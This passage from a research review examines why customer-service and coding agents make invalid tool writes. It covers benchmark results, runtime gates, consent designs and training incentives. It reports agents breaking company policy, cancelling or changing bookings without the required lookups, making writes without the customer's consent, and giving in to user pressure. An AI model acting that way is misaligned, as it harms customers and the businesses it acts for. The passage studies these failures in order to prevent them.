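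Outdated notes can also lead an agent to attempt invalid writes. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced an event that locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With reasoning and notes, it made the mistake in 21 cases. In a rerun, labelling each event with its position in the sequence cut such errors from 26 to 13, so the model had partly been confusing new events with old ones.

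Neither an accurate table of all the locks nor filler text of the same length reproduced the benefit of reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a different history, the model acted on it even where its own history contradicted it. Similarly, in the purchasing project, a correct checklist often failed to change what the agent did. A fact in the prompt has an effect only if the model works out what it means for the next action, and reasoning lets it do so.

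Tracking is harder in the lock task than in customer service, because τ-bench's write tools return the updated record, whereas the lock-task agents had to infer the new value. Both models are also very small, so their error rates should not be applied to a current customer-service agent.

### Where enforcement helped and where it hurt

The airline experiment with 16 coded rules, described earlier, comes from the appendix to the purchasing study. Its gate helped Qwen3-235B but made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke a rule that the gate could check. Model size does not explain this difference. The rules caught a forbidden write in 24% of runs by each of Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but in 3% of runs by Qwen3.5-9B, which is smaller than Qwen3.6-35B.

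The most direct evidence on lost records comes from the version that displayed facts and verdicts without blocking anything. It prevented most of Qwen3-235B's forbidden writes, so the agent seems to have made those writes because it did not know what the record implied. But the agent may never have looked up or calculated some of the displayed facts, so the experiment cannot show that it had read them and then lost track of them. Four forbidden writes remained, one of them made after the display had marked that action as not permitted. In the version with warnings, agents sometimes overrode a warning under pressure from the customer, which is a separate cause of invalid writes.

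Enforcement did harm on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent has to remember 81 tasks and do each one when its cue appears. The cue may be an event in a short story or a time on a clock that the agent has to check. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and wrong choices. Zhang and colleagues ran each version four times:

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
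| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record of tasks and their cues | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction naming the tasks now due | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks it judges not due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The gate used another call to the same model to judge whether a cue had appeared in the story, which is a matter of interpretation. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, and about 17 of those choices were correct. The agent did better with the record and no gate. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the small differences in the table may not hold for other weeks.

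The purchasing project had the same weakness in a milder form. With the standard wording, the software identified the step each request referred to almost perfectly. When another model reworded the requests, its accuracy fell only to 98%, but success with the gate dropped from 1.00 to 0.78 on 64 episodes. The software matched phrases like "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong step, then gave the agent an unqualified instruction not to do work that was still due. Results barely changed in the checklist version, where the agent interpreted the request itself.

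### Extra and missing writes

Cuadron and colleagues approached the problem from the other end and asked which mistakes go with failed runs. The odds quoted earlier for Claude Sonnet 4 come from their logistic regression, in which W and R are the numbers of write and read calls in a run, and W\* and R\* are the numbers in a successful reference run:

log(odds of success) = a + b × |W − W\*| + c × |R − R\*|

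The odds ratio for writes is e^b. It gives the factor by which the odds of success change with each extra or missing write:

| Model | Domain | Odds ratio per write mismatch | Odds ratio per read mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
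| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If a run had an even chance of success, one write mismatch would lower it to about 26% for GPT-5 on retail (0.35/1.35) and about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline. The abstract gives the maximum reduction in the odds of success as 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but the regression results show the reverse, so the abstract appears to have swapped the domains.

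These ratios measure how strongly write errors are linked to failed runs, but not why agents make them. Final-state scoring makes an extra or missing write fail a run almost by definition. An agent that wrongly cancels Mara's flight produces the same final-state mismatch whether it lost track of the record, misunderstood the rule or believed a false story. A missing read may have caused the wrong write, but the regression attributes the failure mainly to the write.

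The measure also compares only the number of calls, so cancelling the wrong order instead of the right one gives a write mismatch of zero even though the run fails. The regression would miss many of Qwen3.6-35B's airline errors for this reason. The faulty answer keys distort the measure too, because an agent that correctly withheld the $150 certificate was counted as making one write too few.

Cuadron and colleagues used the result to design SABER, a safeguard that acts mainly before writes. A second model restates each proposed write in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. SABER also inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules before the write. It divides the conversation into blocks, summarises them and keeps only the blocks most relevant to the customer's latest message.

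On the corrected tasks, Qwen3-235B Thinking rose from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on airline but lost 1.3 on retail. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on airline and 1.6 on retail. These figures are averages over three runs, reported without intervals.

A separate test with Qwen3-235B Thinking shows what the reminder and the confirmation each contributed:

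| Corrected tasks | No safeguard | Reminder | Confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

The gain from the reminder is consistent with models losing track of the policy by the time they write. The effect of confirmation is harder to interpret because the simulated customer knows the goal of the task and can correct a misunderstanding. All the versions with a safeguard also filtered the conversation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter transcript. On retail, the two measures together did slightly worse than either one alone.

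### Longer transcripts

The case for SABER includes the claim that errors grow as the conversation gets longer, but Cuadron and colleagues support it with earlier research and no measurement of their own. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, measured the effect with 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions fixed and increased the amount of data that the agent had to read, from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (word fragments). A script then checked the final state, as in τ-bench. Each figure is the share of 75 runs that succeeded:

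| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

In one run, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46, so it had acquired the fact and then lost it. Other failures had different causes. One agent fetched only the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found no match and stopped, so it never saw the records it needed.

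Factors other than forgetting also contribute to the decline. With more data, the agent has more exams to copy and more products to check, and a single error makes the run fail. At 256,000 tokens, the data also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's limit of 200,000, so the earliest text had to be cut.

Agents can also lose track of the record when the transcript is short. In the purchasing project, the transcript version used an average of only 3,100 tokens per turn, yet Qwen3-235B's success rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.50 for projects of 5 to 18 steps, with no steady decline as the number of steps grew. A shorter customer-service conversation may therefore still need a check before the write.

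### Calls that assume missing files

Coding agents make a related mistake when they issue a command for a file that does not exist or import a function that a program does not contain. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, call this hallucinated tool use and define it in terms of preconditions:

H(a, s) = the conditions assumed by call a that are false in state s

A call counts as hallucinated if H contains at least one condition. For instance, a script that imports `env` from a module assumes that the module defines `env`. If the module defines only `Env`, the condition is false and the import fails.

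The researchers examined 4,398 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported problems in Python software. An automated search flagged failed commands and editor errors, and two people then judged the candidates. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, or about 8%. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Affected runs averaged 5.3 such calls if they failed and 3.1 if they succeeded.

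Shan and colleagues tracked what happened after the first bad call in 1,606 episodes. Agents that corrected the call took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30.3% of the episodes, the agent never corrected the call. It continued for a median of 18 more steps and the run failed, though the bad call may not have caused the failure.

False assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43.3% of the calls, and false assumptions about Python modules and their contents for 41.9%. Most of the remaining calls had the wrong arguments for the tool. These categories don't explain why the agent made a false assumption. It may have seen the folder and misremembered it, or guessed a likely name without looking. The high rate therefore shows that agents often act on false beliefs about their surroundings, but it doesn't show how often they had correct information earlier.

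The researchers also built a detector that extracts such conditions from a proposed call and tests them without running the call. On 2,508 labelled calls, it caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls, 94.0% of its warnings were correct, and it took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models used as judges caught 53.5%, with 69.4% of its warnings correct, and took 17.7 seconds.

Shan and colleagues took 79 tasks where the detector had found a bad call, replayed each run up to that call, blocked it and let the agent continue. The agents used 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens than in the original runs, but they solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. Most of the blocked calls would have produced an error anyway, as an invalid call to a self-enforcing tool does, so the earlier warning saved effort but did not prevent a silent violation.

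## Acting on the user's word instead of the record

Even an agent that hasn't lost track of anything can make an invalid write, either because it never read the record or because it let the customer overrule it. Suppose an airline customer gives a reservation number, says "I booked this morning" and asks to cancel. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and one read call would show the booking time. If the agent cancels without making that call, whether the cancellation is valid depends on whether the customer told the truth.

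*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents skip a required lookup but still leave the database in the correct final state. The paper calls these runs near-misses. Final-state scoring gives them full credit.

### Replaying a check against the transcript

The method relies on ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into Python checks for write tools. Rabinovich and colleagues did not use the checks to stop any calls. They replayed them after each conversation had ended:

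1. A program finds a write in the transcript, such as `cancel_reservation` with its reservation number.
2. It runs the generated check for that tool with the same arguments. To apply the 24-hour rule, the check needs the booking time, so it asks for `get_reservation_details`.
3. The program searches the transcript before the write for that lookup, or for another one that returned the same fact.
4. If it finds neither, the agent made the write without the necessary information.

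Say it is 15:00 and the record shows that the customer booked at 08:20. The reservation is 6 hours and 40 minutes old, so the policy allows the cancellation. An agent that cancelled on the customer's word has the correct final database, but step 3 finds no lookup and the run counts as a near-miss. If the record instead shows a booking from 13 days ago, exactly the same behaviour is a policy violation and the run fails:

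| Agent's habit | Customer really booked this morning | Customer booked 13 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking time | Cancels and passes | Refuses and passes |
| Believes the customer | Cancels and passes (near-miss) | Cancels and fails |

The search in step 3 has to recognise equivalent lookups, which is difficult. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly. Code written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but it overlooked many lookups that agents had made, so it would have put the rate at 17 to 20%. The published results use Claude's code.

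The test is lenient in that it checks only whether the agent fetched the fact at some point before the write. An agent that read the booking time and then ignored it, as Qwen3-235B did with finished steps in the purchasing project, counts as adequately informed.

### Right outcomes with a lookup missing

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on the 50 corrected airline tasks, four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The table shows their results, plus violations as a share of failures and the approximate number of near-misses, both calculated from their figures.

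| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a violation | Violations as a share of failures | Runs with a write | Near-misses | Near-misses per run with a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 48.0% | 12.0% | 25% | 98 | 17 | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 22.0% | 54% | 116 | 14 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 20.5% | 90% | 85 | 12 | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 18.2% | 46% | 93 | 8 | 8.6% |
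| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 20.7% | 34% | 144 | 12 | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 19.5% | 72% | 97 | 14 | 14.4% |

The near-miss rates range from 8.4% to 17.3% of runs that contained a write. Each model had only 8 to 17 cases, so the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

The last column also understates the problem for Qwen2.5-72B. Only a passing run can be a near-miss, and this model passed only about 78 of its 200 runs, so many of its 144 runs with a write must have failed. At least 15% of its passing runs with a write (12 of at most 78) lacked a required lookup.

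Most near-misses involved `update_reservation_flights`, the tool for changing flights. Fewer involved cancellations or new bookings, and none involved changes to passenger details. Agents most often skipped the `get_flight_status` lookup. The policy requires a new flight to have the status "available", and agents often changed flights without confirming this. Customers seldom mention a flight's status, so these cases look more like assumptions by the agent than misplaced trust in the customer. The researchers had added this lookup to the benchmark themselves, so that part of the count involves a tool that agents in other studies didn't have.

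Agents also changed flights without calling `get_user_details`, which lists the customer's current payment methods. They used the payment method from the original reservation, which may no longer be valid. Unless the write tool checks the payment method, the airline may send a refund to a card the customer has closed.

### Violations as a share of failures

Explicit violations are more common than near-misses. ToolGuard's checks found explicit violations in 12 to 22% of all runs. Rabinovich and colleagues state that violations account for about 25% of failures, but in their table this is true only of GPT-5-chat. For the other five models, the share ranges from 34% to 90%, and for all six together it is 47%.

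They also describe a generally positive correlation between failures and violations, but across the six rows the coefficient is about −0.2, which for so few models means no clear relationship. Five of the six violation rates lie between 18% and 22%, while the failure rates range from 23% to 61%. Gemini 3 Pro broke the policy just as often as Qwen2.5-72B but made far fewer other mistakes, so violations make up most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures.

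This result suggests that better models may not solve the problem unaided, although it comes from one set of 50 tasks. A language model also wrote the checks, and if it coded a rule too strictly, an ordinary failure would count as a violation.

### Facts that the customer supplies

Agents may accept a claim because it comes with the request. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives discounts to members. A customer asks for an appointment, supplies a customer number and a card, and adds "I am a Gold member". Nearly every agent they tried calculated the price without looking up the membership. The price is right if the customer is a Gold member, so the missing check goes unnoticed until someone lies about their membership.

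Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, suggests that a simple lie can persuade a model. *Talked Out of the Truth*, a 2026 test of models that answer questions about images and text, reports that a bare statement of a wrong answer persuaded the model in 57.9% of cases on average. An appeal to authority succeeded in 45.1% of cases, and an appeal to what other people think in 39.8%.

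More conversation can make this worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that extra turns and opportunities for revision made models give in more often, and that false pressure lowered their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. Neither experiment gave the model a database to check the claim against, so the rates don't apply to a customer-service agent that can look up a booking.

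Tools can check some of these claims instead of leaving them to the model. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on a utility company's billing line. Every account tool blocks access until a verification tool has matched the caller's account number, name and one further detail. Verification locks after three failed attempts. Later tool calls use the verified account, as in the sounder design for order ownership, but the agent still has to judge from the conversation whether the caller has agreed to a payment plan.

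A reviewer can apply the same principle to conditions that no tool enforces. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instructs a second model to accept only values that tool results confirm, and to treat a condition as unmet if the required lookup never happened. Under that instruction, the user's claim "I booked this morning" would not be enough to approve the cancellation.

### Insistence, impatience and eagerness

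An agent may look up the right fact and still give in when the customer objects. The clearest example so far comes from healthcare tests by Li and colleagues, in which persistent pressure halved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate. Other researchers test agents with users who deliberately try to make them break a policy, and several teams have simulated ordinary customers who are impatient.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, kept the goals of 157 τ-bench tasks the same and changed how the customer behaved. Their impatient customer gets angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. The customer then insults, threatens or hurries the agent, and the chance of an outburst rises each time. Other customers chat about unrelated topics or ask for services that the agent cannot provide. Each success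 rate is an average of four runs per task:

| Agent | Cooperative | Impatient | Off-topic chat | Unavailable services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5% | 45.1% | 39.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 10.0% |

Customer impatience lowered the scores of four of the models by 3 to 4 points and made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini's. Off-topic chat lowered every model's score more than impatience did. All the agents apologised far more to impatient customers, which used up some of the 30 steps they had for each task. The lower scores could come from running out of steps, so they don't show that anger made the agents approve forbidden requests. Shim and colleagues also left out eight tasks in which the right response was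 to transfer the customer to a person, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily.

*ECom-Bench* (2025) varied three customer traits separately in 20 online-shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. When the customer was calm and clear, changing his patience from high to low reduced success from 58.3% to 48.1%. Averaged over all eight combinations of traits, low patience lowered success by 5.9 points, vague language by 8.3 and anger by 2.5. The researchers chose tasks they expected the customer's personality to influence, so the effects are probably smaller in ordinary tasks. Here too, the scores combine every kind of failure.

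Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) did find actual policy violations in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, which has 580 tasks with emotional customers in ten domains. Even among the stronger models, violation rates reached about 67% under some conditions in telehealth and 91% in telecom. These figures compare emotions with one another, not with a neutral customer, so they can't show how many violations the emotions caused. In a separate analysis of failed runs, policy breaches and awkward interaction together made up 4 to 10% of the faults in each domain. Missing or unnecessary actions and misunderstood requests were much more common.

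All of these customers are language models, and the choice of model can change an agent's success rate by much more than the 3 or 4 points from impatience. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. On τ-Emotion-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 55.9% to 77.5% when GLM-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B as the customer.

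Some agents make unwarranted writes without any pressure from the user. Qwen2.5-72B made a write in 144 of its 200 airline runs, compared with 85 to 116 for the other five models. Rabinovich and colleagues read the transcripts and found that it went to excessive lengths to fulfil requests, sometimes against the policy and sometimes when the task called for no write. It also failed more often than any other model. Yet its violation rate of 20.7% was close to that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, and was lower than theirs relative to the number of runs with a write. Many of its unnecessary writes must therefore have been calls that the policy permits.

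### What counts as a yes

One precondition, the customer's agreement to a write, does depend on the customer's word because the agent can't look it up. A sample policy for a travel agent in Microsoft's *data generation* documentation has nearly the same confirmation rule as τ-bench.

Under such a rule, the request does not count as confirmation. If Mara writes "please cancel B20", the agent still has to tell her what it is about to do, including where the refund will go. If she answers "yes, but put it on my gift card", she has agreed to a different write from the one in the summary. A careful agent would restate the action with the new refund method and ask again. Many customers would find that tiresome, and an agent under pressure to be quick may skip the second confirmation.

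A yes also settles only what the customer is entitled to decide. Mara can choose which of her reservations to cancel, but her agreement cannot make an uninsured economy ticket refundable. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a way to separate these questions. It starts from the claims that a request takes for granted. "Cancel my reservation" presupposes, for example, that the customer has only one. An action is licensed if every such claim is in one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

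- **Settled:** the agent has seen that the claim is true, for instance because a complete list of reservations contains only one.
- **Resolved:** the agent has raised the question, and the user has decided it by naming the reservation or approving the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has acted and then told the user about the other reservation while it can still undo the action.

In τ-bench, the agent can't undo an airline cancellation because it has no tool for reinstating a reservation, so it has to look or ask before it cancels. The standard concerns what the user meant, so an action can meet it and still break the company's policy.

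Whether one confirmation can cover several writes depends on design as well as wording, and the choice changes gemma-4-26B's measured violation rate on airline tasks by almost half. Sankar and colleagues use a strict design that ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the stored records, and their guard accepts it only once. If the price changes after Mara agrees, her confirmation is no longer valid. The guard also records an approved call before the tool runs, so a single-use operation cannot run twice while its outcome is unknown.

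Other systems let one confirmation cover several actions. *PrefIx* (2026) describes users who prefer to confirm once for a group of related actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested software in which a user's consent sets a boundary, and later calls within that boundary go ahead without asking again. In a study with 16 participants, this reuse of consent covered 41.9% of tool calls. Fifteen participants preferred it to the usual choice between "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The sample is small, but the result suggests that people will accept fewer questions if they can see what they are agreeing to.

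A broad yes is dangerous because each write looks harmless but their combined effect does not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore recommends an approval screen that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact pending action and states its combined effect with the earlier steps. If the arguments change after the review, the software should check again. For a customer with two cancellations, a reasonable compromise would be to list both reservations and both refunds in one question and let the customer approve them together.

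If a cancellation tool refuses calls unless the agent fills in a `user_confirmed` argument as true, an agent that wrongly believes the user said yes will still write "true". *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) doesn't count such flags as safeguards, on the grounds that the decision has to come from outside the model. With the Model Context Protocol, the user's application can ask the user before it forwards a call, or the server can send a question through the application. If the application doesn't support such questions, the server has to decide alone, and the specification doesn't define whether it should proceed or refuse.

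### Whether training encourages the habit

Developers often train agents on simulated tasks and reward them for reaching the correct final database. One hypothesis is that this teaches them to skip lookups and confirmations. In the cancellation example, an agent that checks the booking time passes whether or not the customer is honest. An agent that believes every customer fails only when someone lies. If a share q of the customers in such tasks lie, the expected rewards are:

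checks the record: 1  
believes the customer: 1 − q

If no user lies in training, q is 0 and the two habits earn the same reward. Any penalty for extra steps would then favour the agent that doesn't check the record. The same reasoning applies more strongly to confirmation, because runs with unconfirmed writes can pass, as some of gemma-4-26B's did.

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) found more such runs on τ²-bench, using a language model to judge whether agents had obtained consent before their writes. On retail tasks, Qwen3-14B had consent for 34.2% of its 196 writes, but 50.5% of the 196 were in passing runs. At least 16.3% of the writes, or about 32, were therefore made without consent in runs that passed. Training agents to pass would reward such writes, but this doesn't show that the incentive produced any particular model's habits.

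Training on people's ratings could have a similar effect. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that it can teach a model that agreeing with the user reliably earns reward. Shim and colleagues suspect that such training explains the many apologies to impatient customers, but they didn't test this.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that the choice of training conversations matters. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful bookings with cooperative customers. It solved 91.6% of tasks with cooperative customers, but 61.2% when customers also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7%. The agent has to decline or ignore those extra requests, much as it has to decline a forbidden cancellation. However, the experiment measured completed bookings,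 not invalid writes.

Small Qwen3 models trained with the method of Singh and colleagues generally violated the policy less often than they had before training, although the method might have been expected to discourage checks. Its simulated customer ends the conversation if the agent asks too many unnecessary questions, and such a run earns a reward of −1. The researchers kept only the 2,723 of 7,048 runs that produced the correct final database without the customer leaving for this reason, and trained the models on a selection of them. This filter did not reward lookups or confirmations for their own sake.

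That result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. The training conversations came from Qwen3.8-27B, a much stronger model, and the small models may have learned its better habits along with its successes. Singh and colleagues describe their evidence on why the training worked as correlational.

Several teams have built rewards that also look at how the agent reached its result. For *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, a reward should verify that the agent gathered the prerequisites before it made a write. Judging the text alone was badly misleading there: 169 of 180 trials had satisfactory content, but only 92 left the student's records in the correct state. *StateAlign* (2026) ends a training run with zero reward if the agent attempts the main action before it has obtained the information it needs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training*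 (2026) defines the reward as

r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not, v is the number of executed calls that a policy gate would have refused, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one version of the method, the model then trains only on its own runs with u = 1 and v = 0.

This kind of gate would catch a cancellation outside the 24-hour window. It would allow the near-miss in which the customer happened to be honest, unless one of its rules also required the lookup. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks. They would reward one copy only for the final state of the database and the other for checking first as well, then compare how often each acts on an unverified claim.

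## Checks placed between the agent and the tool

Whatever leads an agent to propose an invalid write, the software around the model can still stop the call before it reaches the tool. A gate does this in four steps:

1. It intercepts the proposed write and holds it back. Most gates let lookups through unchecked.
2. It gathers evidence, such as the stored record, the results of earlier tool calls and the customer's messages.
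3. It evaluates the conditions that apply to this tool.
4. It passes the call on, or refuses it and returns a reason to the agent.

When programmers can edit the tool, it is usually better to check a rule about the record inside the tool, because the check then covers every program that uses it. But many shops rent their order system from another company and cannot change its code. A gate can then add a missing rule, such as requiring the order to belong to the customer in the chat.

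A tool can't check some rules even if its code can be changed. For example, neither the arguments of a cancellation call nor the order record shows whether the agent verified Mara's identity first, or whether she agreed to the cancellation. To check such rules, a gate needs a log of the conversation with every tool call and its result. If each approval covers only one write, the gate must also mark Mara's approval as used in the log once the first cancellation has run.

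A gate can check only the calls that pass through it, so the design in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the agent no passwords or keys for the systems it changes. A separate connector holds them and needs current permission from the gate before each consequential call. The gate can allow the call, hold it, refer it to a person or deny it. Older programs that write to the same records by another route bypass the gate unless someone connects them to it.

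### Changes after the gate has checked

A gate reads the record first and the tool writes to it afterwards, so the record can change in between. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the consequences for sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment, just before the write. Some changes made the write unsafe, and others were harmless:

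| Protection | Unsafe writes, of 3,520 trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | not given |
| Version number tested in the write | 0 | 80% |
| Safety condition tested in the write | 0 | 0 |

Writing with no check gave the same 45.5% rate as writing after a separate check. Five of the eleven scripted conditions (45.5%) contained a harmful change, so the separate check stopped none of them. In a real shop, such changes would rarely fall between the check and the write, and the rate would be far lower.

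A condition inside a write blocks only the hazards it checks for. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions blocked none of them. They also found that the version number should come from the software that served the lookup. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave a different number from the one they had been shown, and the write went through when that number matched the changed record.

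When a tool can't be edited, a gate in front of it can close the gap between the check and the write only if the tool accepts a version number or a condition with the call. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes replacing a risky pair of calls with one tool that does both the check and the write, but someone has to build that tool.

### A gate that uses only what the agent has looked up

Uddin and colleagues built LedgerAgent to stop looked-up facts from getting lost. The agent has both a display of the records and a gate, which rely on a ledger where every record has a fixed address, such as `orders.1234`. Ordinary code copies the result of each successful lookup to its address. Before every reply, the software adds the whole ledger to the prompt, alongside the usual transcript and policy.

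Claims by the customer or the agent never enter these records, and failed calls don't change them. The results of successful writes don't change them either, although τ-bench's write tools return the updated record. The ledger still shows the old record after a write, until the agent looks it up again.

Programmers wrote the gate's 28 conditions as code, with 10 for airline, 12 for retail and 6 for telecom. One retail condition requires the order to belong to the identified customer, which τ-bench's own tools do not check. An airline condition requires any flight used in a change to have appeared in an earlier search, so the agent cannot switch a customer to a flight number it made up.

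There are three outcomes:

- **Allow:** the call runs unchanged.
- **Revise:** the gate removes the call and tells the model which condition failed, so that the model can correct the call or look up missing evidence.
- **Block:** the gate removes the call, and the agent has to refuse the request.

In one retail run, a customer who had paid for a $989.70 tablet with a gift card wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The gate returned "revise", the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the corrected call ran. The gate repeated a check already in τ-bench's return tool, which would also have rejected the Mastercard.

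### A refused cancellation

In airline task 28, the gate applies a check that the tool doesn't. The customer, Amelia Rossi, wants to cancel reservation SI5UKW for a refund and says she will not accept a "no". The agent looks up the reservation and then her user record, and the code copies both into the ledger. The model then proposes `cancel_reservation` for SI5UKW, although the ledger in its prompt shows an uninsured basic-economy ticket booked several days earlier.

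The gate first confirms that the reservation belongs to her. It then tests the four grounds on which the airline allows a cancellation:

| Ground | Ledger | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Booked in the last 24 hours | Booked on 11 May 2024, several days earlier | No |
| Business class | Basic economy | No |
| Insurance that covers the reason | No insurance | No |
| Flight cancelled by the airline | No such flight recorded | No |

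The outcome is "block", so the call never reaches the tool, which would have accepted it. Rossi then demands that the agent add insurance retroactively or get a supervisor. The agent rereads the reservation, explains that neither the insurance nor the cancellation is possible, and refers her to a supervisor. The reference solution contains no writes, so the run passes.

The decision was correct, but the last row of the table has weak support. The trace shows no lookup of the flights' status before the refusal, so the gate treated a missing record as evidence that the airline had not cancelled. If the airline had cancelled a flight, the refusal would have been wrong. A "revise" decision with a request to look up the flight status would have been safer. The gate's message also suggested that the agent "add insurance first if eligible", but the airline never allows insurance to be added after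 booking.

### Gains in three domains and losses in telecom

Uddin and colleagues ran each task four times with and without LedgerAgent, with GPT-5 mini as the customer. The fourth domain, telehealth, comes from another benchmark and has only 20 tasks. Its version of LedgerAgent had the ledger but no gate. Each cell gives success without and then with LedgerAgent:

| Domain | k | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
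|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1 | 69.0% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 63.0% |
| Airline | 4 | 44.0% → 52.0% | 40.0% → 56.0% | 36.0% → 40.0% |
| Retail | 1 | 57.5% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 33.6% → 58.1% |
| Retail | 4 | 24.6% → 41.2% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 7.0% → 21.1% |
| Telecom | 1 | 90.8% → 76.5% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 81.8% → 74.8% |
| Telecom | 4 | 71.9% → 64.0% | 50.9% → 62.3% | 53.5% → 58.8% |
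| Telehealth | 1 | 15.0% → 25.0% | 20.0% → 27.5% | 18.8% → 28.8% |
| Telehealth | 4 | 10.0% → 15.8% | 15.8% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 15.0% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 ran only the retail and airline tasks, where their average success at k = 1 rose by 12.2 and 15.5 points. None of these figures comes with an uncertainty interval.

In telecom, all three models did worse at k = 1, and Kimi K2.5 lost 14.3 points. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still improved at k = 4, so they succeeded in fewer runs overall but were more consistent about which tasks they solved. The paper does not explain the losses. They may occur because the customer changes phone settings during the conversation, while the ledger keeps showing the old values in every prompt until the agent looks them up again.

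The paper also states that LedgerAgent helped on tasks that require a write, particularly in telecom. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because 94 of the 114 telecom tasks require a write.

Uddin and colleagues credit both the ledger and the gate for the improvement, but they don't compare the ledger with and without the gate. The only hint comes from telehealth, where success rose by 7.5 to 10 points at k = 1 (6 to 8 runs out of 80) without a gate. This fits the airline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where displaying facts and verdicts helped almost as much as a gate. The display may therefore account for most of LedgerAgent's improvement too, with the gate mainly blocking the forbidden writes it covers. Without the missing comparison, it is also unclear whether the telecom losses come from the six conditions or from the display.

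Of the remaining failures, 70.3% occurred because the agent never took a required action, and another 20.4% because it used wrong arguments. In retail, the agent often agreed to change several items, ran into a payment limit and transferred the customer to a person, although the policy still allowed part of the change. In telecom, missing actions made up 98.7% of failures.

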